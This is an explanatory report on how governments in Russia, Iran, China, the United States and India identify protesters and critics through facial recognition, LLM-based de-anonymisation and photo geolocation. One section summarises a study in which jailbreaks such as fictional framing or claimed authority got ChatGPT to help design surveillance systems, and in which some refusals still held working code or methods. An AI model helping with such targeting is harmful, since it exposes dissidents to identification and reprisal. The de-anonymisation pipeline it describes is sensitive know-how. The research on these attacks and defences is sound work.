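OVD-Info's latest published total appears to be at least 595 detentions using facial recognition in 2021 and 2022. This equals the 454 detentions after protests in 2021 plus the 141 preventive ones in 2022, so it seems to include all the 2021 detentions, even those with no direct evidence of face search. The true number could therefore be lower, but it could also be higher because OVD-Info hears of only some cases. The authorities reported in February 2023 that police had detained 7,713 people with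 the help of Sphere, but OVD-Info does not say how many were protesters. More recent protest figures would probably be smaller, since arrests at protests in 2025 fell to a third of the 2024 number. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026), which reports this drop, does not regard it as a sign of milder repression.

By the end of 2022, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits in Russian courts with help from OVD-Info, which reported in August 2023 that judges had rejected every one decided by then. Police have also used Sphere since September 2022 to find men for the war, and in October 2025 a rights group said they were using it to detain men who had challenged their conscription in court. One of its clients, aged 19, was taken from the metro to a conscription centre where about 20 others were reportedly being held, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain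 Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025).

### From VKontakte profiles to city cameras

NtechLab launched FindFace as a search of public VKontakte profile pictures, then adapted the software for surveillance cameras. In September 2017, Moscow connected more than 3,000 cameras to a facial recognition system. During the 2018 football World Cup, about 500 cameras in several Russian cities used a version called FindFace Security, and police detained about 180 people with its help. Both World Cup figures come from Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, a state corporation with an interest in NtechLab's success. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) describes Rostec as the holding company through which NtechLab belongs to Russia's military-industrial complex.

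Estimates of the system's later size differ widely. The European Court of Human Rights states that all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition by September 2020. According to a 2024 press report cited by the EUAA, only a third of the city's approximately 230,000 cameras had it. Moscow also uses algorithms from another Russian company, VisionLabs, so a face search there may not involve FindFace.

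With cameras, the software now compares the faces of passers-by with a list of people the authorities want to find. The authorities no longer need millions of profile pictures, only one usable photograph of each person on the list. That photograph can come from a public profile if no official picture is available.

In 2020, Anna Kuznetsova, a Moscow resident, found a seller on the dark web who offered searches of the city's cameras. She sent a photograph of herself and received a report on her movements over the previous month, with addresses from 79 cameras. A buyer could have done the same with a stranger's profile picture. Two police officers later pleaded guilty to their part in the sale. They were fined 10,000 and 20,000 roubles, about the price of one such search, according to OVD-Info.

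### What the Iranian contracts show

NtechLab also sold the software abroad. In March 2026 the journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners, including Le Monde and Der Spiegel, published details of contracts from leaked Russian and Iranian company files. Abdelilah and Métézeau report that NtechLab's chief executive signed an agreement in August 2019 allowing an Iranian start-up, Rasad Intelligent Technologies, to act as NtechLab's "systems integration partner". Another Iranian company, Kama, took over this role after a merger. According to information the journalists consulted, the head of Kama is a member of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that led the suppression of recent protests.

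The contract most relevant to posted images dates from 3 November 2020, when Kama licensed FindFace to a company called BPO for an unlimited period for 4 billion rials, then about €80,000. This version worked on recorded images and videos that a user uploads, and could identify "100 million faces" in under three seconds. That capacity exceeds Iran's population of roughly 90 million, but it does not show whose photographs the buyers loaded.

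In August 2021 a second contract covered live identification from 200 cameras for nearly 9 billion rials (about €180,000, or about €900 per camera). The database could hold 300 million "events", meaning occasions when the software identifies a face. Ruckerbauer (2026) explains in *Iran's Use of Facial Recognition Software to Repress the Opposition* that the software lets the authorities identify demonstrators remotely instead of relying on a large police presence, which is why low prices matter.

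The 2021 contract carries the stamps of two buyers, BPO and the company Samaneh Gostar Amin, with the same signature for both. Samaneh Gostar Amin held shares in a subsidiary of Zaeem Technology Development Company, which provided services to the Revolutionary Guards and to the ministries of defence and intelligence. Abdelilah and Métézeau regard BPO as a shell company through which the state hides its purchases. They also cite an internal Kama document as confirmation that the Guards and the intelligence ministry used the software. None of the organisations they contacted in Iran replied. Sharif University of Technology and the city of Mashhad were also customers, and were openly named. The university signed two contracts for "surveillance" in 2020.

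Promotional videos from 2021 show NtechLab's software working on a crowd at a Tehran metro station. It marks each face and lists the person's estimated age, sex and emotion, and whether they have a beard or mask. Another function, called "interaction tracking", lists people who appear together with a target. A face from one picture can lead police to friends and relatives who never attended a protest. The videos were advertisements to Iranian customers, so they show what the software could do in Iran but not an actual police operation.

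### Evidence of use against Iranian protesters

Iranian officials announced in the summer of 2022 that they would use facial recognition in public places, particularly to enforce the rules on women's dress. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that the state was making "far-reaching use of technology to restrict freedom of expression". It cited facial recognition software reportedly installed in April 2024 at the entrance to Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran. The mission also described Nazer, a phone app that police and approved members of the public use to report vehicles carrying women without a hijab. The app identifies vehicles by their number plates, so it doesn't require facial recognition or social media posts.

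The evidence on the most recent protests is less direct. Demonstrations over the cost of living began in late December 2025 and peaked on 8 and 9 January 2026, when, according to early estimates, security forces killed more than 30,000 people. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher who examined the leaked documents, believes the authorities used FindFace during this period because the state "had to deploy all its resources", but he says he is assuming the system was operational. Nobody has been able to verify this inside Iran.

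Fatemi also says the authorities could "download anything from social media", load it together with other recordings, identify the people later and arrest them once the streets are calm. This would resemble the Russian detentions after April 2021, and Telegram channels carried plenty of photographs of the January protests that could be used. But Fatemi is describing what the software can do, and none of the cases in *Eyes of Iran* begins with a post. In one, security forces obtained a bank's camera footage of a man named Mansur handing out leaflets. Mansur says this led them to the school of his 13-year-old daughter, who was seriously injured as they pursued her. His account does not establish whether they used face-search software or recognised him in some other way.

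### How far each claim is established

In this table, "proved" means that documents or official statements establish the claim. "Probable" means that the evidence favours the claim but does not rule out another explanation. "Alleged" means that the claim rests on unconfirmed accounts or possibilities.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow police used a Telegram post as evidence against Glukhin | Proved | Police reports and the conviction |
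| They identified him by searching for his face | Probable | Unexplained speed and the government's silence; the Court accepted it as fact |
| Live recognition led to his arrest | Probable, on weaker evidence | His account and the government's reliance on the camera decree |
| Russian police have used face search against other protesters | Proved | Police reports and a police reply |
| All 595 detentions in OVD-Info's total involved face search | Alleged | Direct evidence in only some of the cases |
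| Russian police matched protesters against their social media photographs | Alleged | Detainees' accounts |
| Police found mourners at Navalny's funeral through online videos | Alleged | Press reports that also mention surveillance cameras |
| Companies linked to Iran's security services bought FindFace | Proved | Leaked contracts |
| Iran used FindFace during the January 2026 protests | Probable | An expert's inference from the purchases and the scale of the crackdown |
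| Iran identified protesters from social media images | Alleged | A described capability, with no published case |

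## How are written posts traced to their authors, and what has China done with them?

Even when a post shows no face, investigators can link an unnamed account to the person who runs it by comparing its writing, posting times and follows with what named people have published elsewhere. Researchers call this de-anonymisation. Language models can now do much of this work for a few dollars per account, and they succeed most often with people who have written a lot in public. Chinese police were paying to trace critics on foreign platforms by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the public evidence that Chinese operators now use language models for monitoring comes from what they typed into ChatGPT, and some of that was sales material.

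When text is traced, as in facial recognition, a probe is compared with a gallery. The probe is the unsigned post, and the gallery is whatever people have published under a known name. Someone who starts an anonymous account today may therefore be identified from a blog they signed ten years ago.

### From keyword filters to language models

The simplest tool is a keyword filter, which scans posts for listed words, such as "rally" and the name of a square, and passes the matches to an officer. It cannot distinguish a call for a demonstration from a complaint about the traffic it causes, and it misses nicknames and deliberate misspellings. A topic classifier handles these cases better because it learns from posts that people have sorted by topic. A language model can work without sorted examples and needs only an instruction in ordinary words.

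Software can also map accounts by drawing a line wherever one follows, answers or reposts another. A common measure of influence on such a map, eigenvector centrality, gives account i the score

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here A<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if accounts i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and λ is a constant that scales the scores. An account scores highly when its contacts do, so someone who rarely posts but knows several organisers can rank above a prolific writer whom few activists follow. The map can also help identify an account's owner. If most of the account's contacts went to the same school in the same years, the owner probably did too.

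Small personal details narrow the search quickly. Suppose an account's posts show that its owner lives in a certain city (true of 1 in 20 people in the pool), works as a nurse (1 in 100) and keeps snakes (1 in 500). If these facts are independent, one person in a million fits all three. In a pool of 89,000 people, the expected number of strangers who fit is

89,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/500 ≈ 0.09

so a person who does fit is probably the right one. Real details are seldom independent, and people misremember or lie, but the principle is old. An often-cited study by Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87 percent of the US population.

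Writing style, including punctuation, spelling and favourite constructions, gives further clues. In a test reported in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), a language model attributed a new short story to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, citing its fragmentary sentences, its frequent use of "For" to open them, and its subject matter. Attribution usually draws on both style and content, as it did here. Regional spelling, slang or the name of a local clinic can also reveal where an author is, as can signs, buildings and plants in photographs.

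### How often language models name the right person

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model with web search could identify people from their posts by itself. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked the model who the person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

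In a second experiment they started from a known person and looked for that person's unnamed account. The system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. It worked in four steps:

1. A language model extracted personal details from each user's posts.
2. The software turned these summaries into embeddings, as face search does with faces, and retrieved the 100 closest accounts.
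3. Language models picked the likeliest of the 100 and checked it against the profile.
4. The system reported a match only if the model's confidence was above a chosen threshold.

The system found 45.1 percent of the accounts at a threshold where 99 percent of its reported matches were correct. An older method that compared fixed lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent.

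These people were not hiding, since they had openly linked their two profiles, and Lermen and colleagues accept that the system may find a smaller share of ordinary users. A careful dissident would presumably be even harder to find. Everyone sought in the test also had an account in the pool, which police seldom know to be true in a real search. At the 99 percent setting, the system reported a wrong account for about 0.46 percent of the people it searched for. If an agency searched for 10,000 people, only 100 of whom had an account in the pool, and errors stayed equally frequent, it would get about 45 correct matches and 46 wrong ones.

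Desai and colleagues removed the web search as well. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, so the model could use only what it had learned in training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best. It correctly identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,136 confidential reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, and gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments.

The Reddit result depended heavily on how much a user had written. The model correctly attributed 69 percent of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2 percent of those by people with none. Results also varied by subject, from 79 percent in a forum for C++ programmers to 13 percent in one on anthropology. An officer can already see the username on a Reddit comment, so this ability matters mainly when the same person writes elsewhere without that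 username. The conference reviews are a closer parallel to that situation, because the model used people's public writing to identify their private texts. But the reviewers were researchers, many with long publication records, and none of the collections consisted of political posts.

The model's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its answers were right. In a quarter of its answers on the public texts, its confidence was 25 percent or more, and 87 percent of those answers were right. For 10,000 texts, that would mean 2,500 names, about 325 of them wrong. The model named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in 0.3 percent of all answers, or 30 per 10,000. That rate is low for research, but a police force that reads millions of posts would collect many false leads.

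A list of suspects makes it easier to identify who wrote a post, as it does in face search. When Desai and colleagues supplied the names of 3,672 conference reviewers, accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 percent. Police who know which students belong to a group have such a list.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether models with web search could identify real people from artificial interviews. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about these people, removed the direct identifiers, and asked 15 combinations of model and settings to name each person. The best five identified 47 to 48 percent. For six of the combinations, only 18 to 45 percent of the names proposed were correct, but 89 to 97 percent of those marked high-confidence were. Wrong answers often named real people. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model missed them,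 it named somebody else in 81.6 percent of cases. Everyone in the test had once introduced themselves publicly on Reddit, so the results do not apply to people who leave few traces.

To test ways of protecting people's identities, Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the interviewee. In 85.3 percent of them, at least one model still identified the interviewee, because an ordinary description of a job and a project was often enough. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and cut average accuracy from 75 to 34 percent, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite texts to hide the author's style. This lowered accuracy, but well-known writers were still easier to recognise than others. Deleting old posts does not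 help against a model that has already learned from them.

A model can use the same knowledge to forge posts. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only the username and forum. For 74 of the 166 users whom it knew well and had recognised from real comments, the model then attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated. A match in style is therefore weak evidence that someone wrote a post, especially if an opponent has a reason to frame them.

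### Finding where a photograph was taken

Language models that accept pictures can also estimate where a photograph was taken, even if the file contains no coordinates. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four collections of photographs in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61 percent accuracy on pictures that resembled social media posts. People tend to photograph things that distinguish a place, which may explain part of the difference.

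*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on 50 personal selfies, and the model located them far more accurately than non-experts did, according to the summary in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). Fifty pictures are too few for a reliable error rate. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes a system that lets a model use other tools and reason in several steps, which cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. A model that answers more often can also be wrong more often, so this helps police only if they check the answers.

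Standard tests have probably misjudged which systems are best at working out where a picture was taken. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five common test collections. In four of them, 56 to 98 percent of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the reference data that specialised systems learn from or search. Such a system can do well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When Jiang and colleagues removed this overlap from one collection, the share of pictures that a leading specialised system placed in the right country fell from 73 to 47 percent. Two general-purpose models that use no such reference data, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, moved into first and second place.

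General chatbots may therefore threaten location privacy more than the older rankings suggested, and people need no special training to use them. A photographer's earlier pictures, if their locations are known, can also help a system locate a new picture that contains few clues of its own.

### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested how far a public chatbot would help someone build such systems. Hussain sent 110 requests to the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were in plain language, and half used jailbreaks, wording meant to get round a model's safeguards, such as a fictional story or a claim of official authority. The table combines both halves.

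| Category | Examples of what the requests covered | Substantive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | Camera networks, biometric checkpoints | 12 of 15 |
| Individual targeting | Predicting from posts who will join a protest | 12 of 17 |
| Surveillance code | Face matching, logging a Telegram group | 11 of 17 |
| Disinformation and censorship | Bot networks, invented news articles | 8 of 18 |
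| Privacy inference | Guessing immigration status from social media | 11 of 16 |
| Autonomous surveillance | Daily briefings on journalists and activists | 8 of 15 |
| Combined systems | Face recognition together with social scoring | 11 of 12 |

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. Of the 22 plain requests that failed, 8 succeeded when Hussain repeated them with a short jailbreak at the start. ChatGPT refused disinformation requests most often. It almost always answered requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, perhaps because they resembled ordinary engineering problems.

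Some refusals still contained useful material. When asked about suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to help identify or "neutralise" dissidents, but then described how a government could combine camera footage, phone records and social media posts to find organisers. Three other refusals included working code for a narrower version of the task.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would help a typical user. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error to see what kinds of output were possible, and one person judged all the answers. The study did not check whether the advice offered more than a web search would. The advice would probably be of little use to a skilled engineer and is likely to help people with few technical skills most, such as staff at a small police department.

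### Chinese police and critics abroad

China's pursuit of its critics online began well before these models. In August 2019, websites and social media channels under the name HKLeaks started publishing the identities and personal details of Hong Kong's pro-democracy protesters. The sites claimed to be the work of local volunteers. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded in 2023 that professional operators had probably run them in line with Chinese state interests, but could not attribute the campaign to a particular agency. A home address or phone number could have come from a public profile, a leaked database or an official file, so HKLeaks doesn't prove that the authorities traced people through their posts.

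Procurement documents give firmer evidence of what the Chinese state wanted to buy. In December 2021 The Washington Post described a Beijing police programme, costing about $216,000, to analyse Western discussion of Hong Kong and Taiwan. The newspaper also found a $320,000 state media project to build a database of foreign journalists and academics from Twitter and Facebook. The same month, The New York Times reported in *A Digital Manhunt* that police were paying contractors to find out who ran critical accounts on these sites, which China blocks.

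One person in the New York Times report was a student with about 100 followers on a Twitter account she believed was anonymous. She had shared news and expressed support for the Hong Kong protesters. Police came to her parents' home while she was visiting, questioned her, and ordered her to delete the account. After she moved abroad to study, they kept calling her and her mother. Her case shows that having few followers does not protect a user, but it does not show how the police found her.

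Pressure of this kind on critics who live abroad is called transnational repression. *China Targets*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) in 2025, draws on interviews with 105 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese authorities had targeted. Half said police or state security officers had intimidated or questioned their relatives back home. Sixty believed someone had followed or spied on them, 27 described online smear campaigns, and 19 had received suspicious messages or faced hacking attempts.

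In several cases, officers questioned relatives soon after the person had attended a protest or another public event abroad. A photograph posted from the event could have identified the person, but so could an informer or someone with a camera in the crowd. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the figures cannot show how common such pressure is among Chinese people abroad. The cases do show why identifying an exile can be useful to a government that cannot arrest them, since officers who have a name can find the exile's parents.

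### What OpenAI found in its users' accounts

Between February 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI published four sets of cases in which people who appeared to be in China used ChatGPT for surveillance work. The company can see what users type but usually not what they do afterwards. It also has a stake in how these cases are understood, since its 2025 report uses the bans to help argue for what it calls "democratic AI". OpenAI has published only excerpts of the conversations.

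OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts that it linked to China partly by their language and working hours, clues that can also expose a dissident. The users wrote sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to these pitches, the tool read posts and comments on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looked especially for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities.

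The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that these reports had gone to embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. All of this comes from the operators' own texts, and OpenAI could not verify it. A vendor has reason to exaggerate what its product does and who uses it. OpenAI directly observed only that the users asked ChatGPT to translate and analyse screenshots, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, and that one of them debugged code that appeared to belong to the monitoring tool.

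OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes several more cases. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, drafted a proposal for a system to warn police when "high-risk" people with Uyghur connections travelled. That system would have compared transport bookings with police records and did not depend on posts. OpenAI could not establish that any Chinese agency had used either system.

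Two other users made the clearest attempts in the reports to identify critics or their funders with a chatbot. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). It describes a user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports described a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad, with 300 operators in one province and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. They were internal progress reports, not sales material, but people who write such reports also have a reason to exaggerate their success.

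OpenAI found public traces of some of the operations. The reports mentioned a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and Voice of America had described such a campaign in 2023. They also mentioned a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and its distinctive title matched that of a site OpenAI already knew. These matches make the user's whole account more credible, but they do not prove who ran each operation.

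The most serious claims remain unconfirmed. The user described the arrest of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, but the reports do not explain how police connected her with it. The user also described operators who posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. The reports claimed that teams had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and mentioned using AI for monitoring and profiling. Much of the other activity was harassment of people whose identities were already known, and some of it had little effect. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on foreign platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

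The June 2026 case is smaller. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) mainly covers propaganda about US trade policy, but the same group of users also asked ChatGPT to design a monitoring system. The system would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not determine which institution they worked for.

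### Why banning accounts has limited reach

OpenAI banned the accounts in all these cases. A ban stops a user from getting further help through that account, but it does not remove a tool that runs on another model. The investigation behind a ban can also produce evidence that nobody else would have found.

The code in the "Peer Review" case most often named Llama 3.1 8B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, and ran it through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI saw no sign that the monitoring tool used its models, and does not know whether anyone put the code into operation. If they did, closing their ChatGPT account would have ended only the help they got with debugging and writing advertisements, and Meta could not have disabled a copy of Llama already on their machines.

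Refusals have the same weakness. In October 2025 the user in the "cyber special operations" case asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons online that its models did not appear to have produced.

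Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run privately, have also become much better at identifying people. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best performers in Wen and Li's experiment. The three open-weight models tested without web search still named between 15 and 28 percent of the interviewees. Desai and colleagues found a larger gap between open-weight and closed models when the models had to recognise an author from one text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in that test, named 5 percent of the conference reviewers, while Claude Fable 5.2 named 55 percent.

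Providers of the strongest closed models could therefore still make some searches harder, but they seldom do. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused under 2 percent of the texts in Desai and colleagues' tests. The setting made a large difference, though. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they sent the same comments through a programming interface. Stricter refusals would also block some legitimate work, such as tracing who wrote anonymous threats, and would give police another reason to use a model on their own computers, where no provider can see the requests.

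## How do the United States and India use the same tools?

Elected governments buy face search and social media monitoring too. The largest known collection of face images scraped from the public web belongs to an American company, and US immigration agents have used it to look up a protester. In July 2026, police in Delhi used facial recognition at student demonstrations. People in both countries can sue the police, question officials and publish leaked documents, so these two cases show how much these freedoms limit surveillance in practice.

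### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied its pictures without permission from Facebook and other social networks, job sites, mugshot archives and news pages, according to *Steal Your Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The company claimed 3 billion images when BuzzFeed News investigated its police customers. By June 2024 it had more than 50 billion, according to Biometric Update's *ICE, FBI expand facial recognition use to protest investigations*, and it now claims more than 70 billion. Someone who posts often may account for hundreds of images, so these totals don't measure how many people are pictured. Coverage was patchy when the gallery was smaller. A user named Williams told BuzzFeed News that he had tested the software on his own photos and got no matches.

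Clearview spread through American public agencies with little supervision. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) reports that more than 7,000 people from 1,803 agencies had run searches, including staff of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Air Force and public schools. Agency heads often did not know about the searches. Some employees had looked up protesters, and others had looked up friends and relatives.

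Regulators abroad have fined Clearview AI, which was still contesting a British fine in October 2026, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. In the United States, its federal business has grown. In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, awarded it a $3.75 million contract.

Clearview is also testing InquiryIQ, an AI assistant for use after a face search produces a possible identification. It searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, and organises the results for an investigator, according to Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. Clearview has not released the prototype to police. The company says a human would have to verify the results, and argues that automating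 the research could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found something.

Police often leave face searches out of their files, so better records would be useful. But if the face match is wrong, InquiryIQ could compile accurate details about the wrong person, such as their address, job and friends. An investigator may then find that person a more convincing suspect than they would from a photograph alone.

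### Searches by immigration agents and the FBI

Federal agents used several systems during Operation Metro Surge, an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025–26. DHS officials have said that agents used two face-search tools there. Only one of them, Clearview, relies on scraped pictures.

| System | What the agent starts with | What it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Any picture | Images scraped from the web, including social media |
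| Mobile Fortify, a phone app | A face in front of the agent | Government photographs |
| The FBI's Next Generation Identification | Any picture, such as a still from a posted video | Government photographs, including mugshots and pictures from driving licences and visa applications |
| Social media monitoring tools | A name, account or topic | Posts, profiles and commercially sold data |

Mobile Fortify runs on technology from the Japanese company NEC, which also supplies British police. Its developers built the app for Customs and Border Protection. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that the app's gallery includes photographs taken at border crossings, so deleting a social media account would not remove anyone from it. A DHS spokeswoman has called the app a lawful tool that agents use nationwide, and photographs and videos show agents pointing it at people during protests.

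Nicole Cleland, a 56-year-old volunteer who observes ICE operations, says that on 10 January 2026 an agent she was driving behind stopped, walked up to her car and addressed her by name. She says he told her that he had facial recognition and that his body camera was recording. Three days later the government cancelled her membership of two programmes that speed travellers through airport checks, without giving a reason. The agent could also have got her name from her number plate, so her account does not prove that he used facial recognition. Local activists say agents told at least seven US citizens in the area that they were being recorded with facial recognition. An agent told another woman that she was now in a "domestic terrorism" database, although his remark is not evidence that such a database exists.

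Public posts were more clearly involved in an FBI case from Minneapolis. Agents took stills from protest videos that people had posted online, ran them through facial recognition as probe images, and used the resulting identification in a criminal complaint over alleged property damage. Biometric Update does not identify the photo database they searched, but it discusses the case alongside the FBI's own system, so the database probably held government photographs.

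The selfie from a Signal group was a private picture, used as the probe to search a gallery drawn from the public web. The man in it, Isaac Sant, is one of 15 people whom prosecutors charged with conspiracy over protests against ICE. Unicorn Riot reports that his lawyer, Kevin Riach, told the court in August 2026 that the government had handed over only two Clearview search results from the investigation, and argued that it should disclose all of them. Clearview has said that its work for DHS focuses on child exploitation and cybercrime, but its 2025 contract also covers attacks on law enforcement officers. Critics argue that this could lead to searches for protesters whom nobody suspects of violence.

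DHS has also spent nearly $10 million on tools for monitoring social media and phones. One supplier, Penlink, sells software that combines social media data into detailed profiles. Another, Paragon, sells software that can break into a phone remotely and reach material the owner never published. In July 2026, Tim Cushing of the technology blog Techdirt described a leaked list, obtained by 404 Media, of tools available across ICE. The tools include smartphone location data, facial recognition apps, and software that lets officials hide who they are online and approach people undercover. The list shows what ICE staff can use, but not how often they use it or on whom.

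In late November 2026, 27 House Democrats led by Delia Ramirez wrote to 12 DHS suppliers, including Clearview, NEC, Penlink and the data analytics company Palantir. They were concerned that DHS was analysing data about people engaged in constitutionally protected activities, as well as tracking immigrants, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies*. They also asked about safeguards for personal data and whether confidentiality agreements prevent the companies from disclosing government work, according to International Business Times UK's *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions* (2026).

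### Foreign students and "Catch and Revoke"

Foreign students can lose their visas over posts written under their own names, which the government can link to them without face search or de-anonymisation. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", a programme in which officials would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. In June 2025 the department also told student visa applicants to set their profiles to public, so those who had kept posts private for safety had to choose between that protection and the visa.

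Evidence from a trial in Boston in July 2025 suggests that officials relied heavily on work others had already done. An official from ICE's investigative branch testified that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or to Jews. The best-known case involved a student newspaper article rather than a social media post. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, lost her visa after she co-wrote the article, which criticised the university's response to the war in Gaza.

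Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views. In January 2026 he limited the remedy largely to members of the two academic associations that had sued. If the government changes a member's immigration status, the court will presume the change was retaliatory. The ruling concerns punishment for speech, so it does not stop officials from reading public posts.

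### The case for these searches

The authorities' best argument for a gallery of scraped photos is that it can help identify abused children. An investigator who finds a video of abuse often has a clear picture of the victim but no name. Police are unlikely to have a mugshot of a young child, and the child may not have a passport, but a relative may have posted a photo online. A search of the public web could then help police find the child's family and town, and rescue the child. DHS acknowledged in a 2024 report that it used Clearview in child exploitation investigations.

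The same reasoning applies to missing people, many of whom have no criminal record. A match with an old profile picture could identify a body or a confused hospital patient and end a family's search. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices many Native American reservations, sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). The article's title indicates that the bureau was already using the software months before it published the procurement notice.

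The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 is the strongest example involving a political crowd. Police arrested few rioters on the spot, and many had come from other states, so local officers had little chance of recognising them. But the rioters and bystanders had filmed one another. Mortensen found that the FBI identified participants partly from images on social media and leads from volunteers. Prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people, some with violent assaults on police officers. Few people would want the police to ignore a posted video of an assault because the attacker was also at a political event.

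The investigation also shows that the use of face search depends heavily on who is in charge. In January 2025, President Trump granted clemency to nearly everyone charged over the Capitol attack. A year later, federal agents under his administration were using face search on people who opposed his immigration policy. A rule that lets police search a crowd for violent offenders needs some way to limit the search to them.

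Officials also point out that US policies usually treat a match as an investigative lead, not proof. If officers follow that rule, a false match wastes some of a detective's time, and the innocent person may never hear of it. The case for these searches therefore depends heavily on how well officers follow the rule.

### When police arrest the wrong person

Journalists and lawyers have linked more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States to facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). That is few compared with all the searches police run, but it includes only cases that became public, and suspects who never learn of a search cannot blame it for their arrest.

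In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, over the face recognition match. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the judge has not decided whether he is liable.

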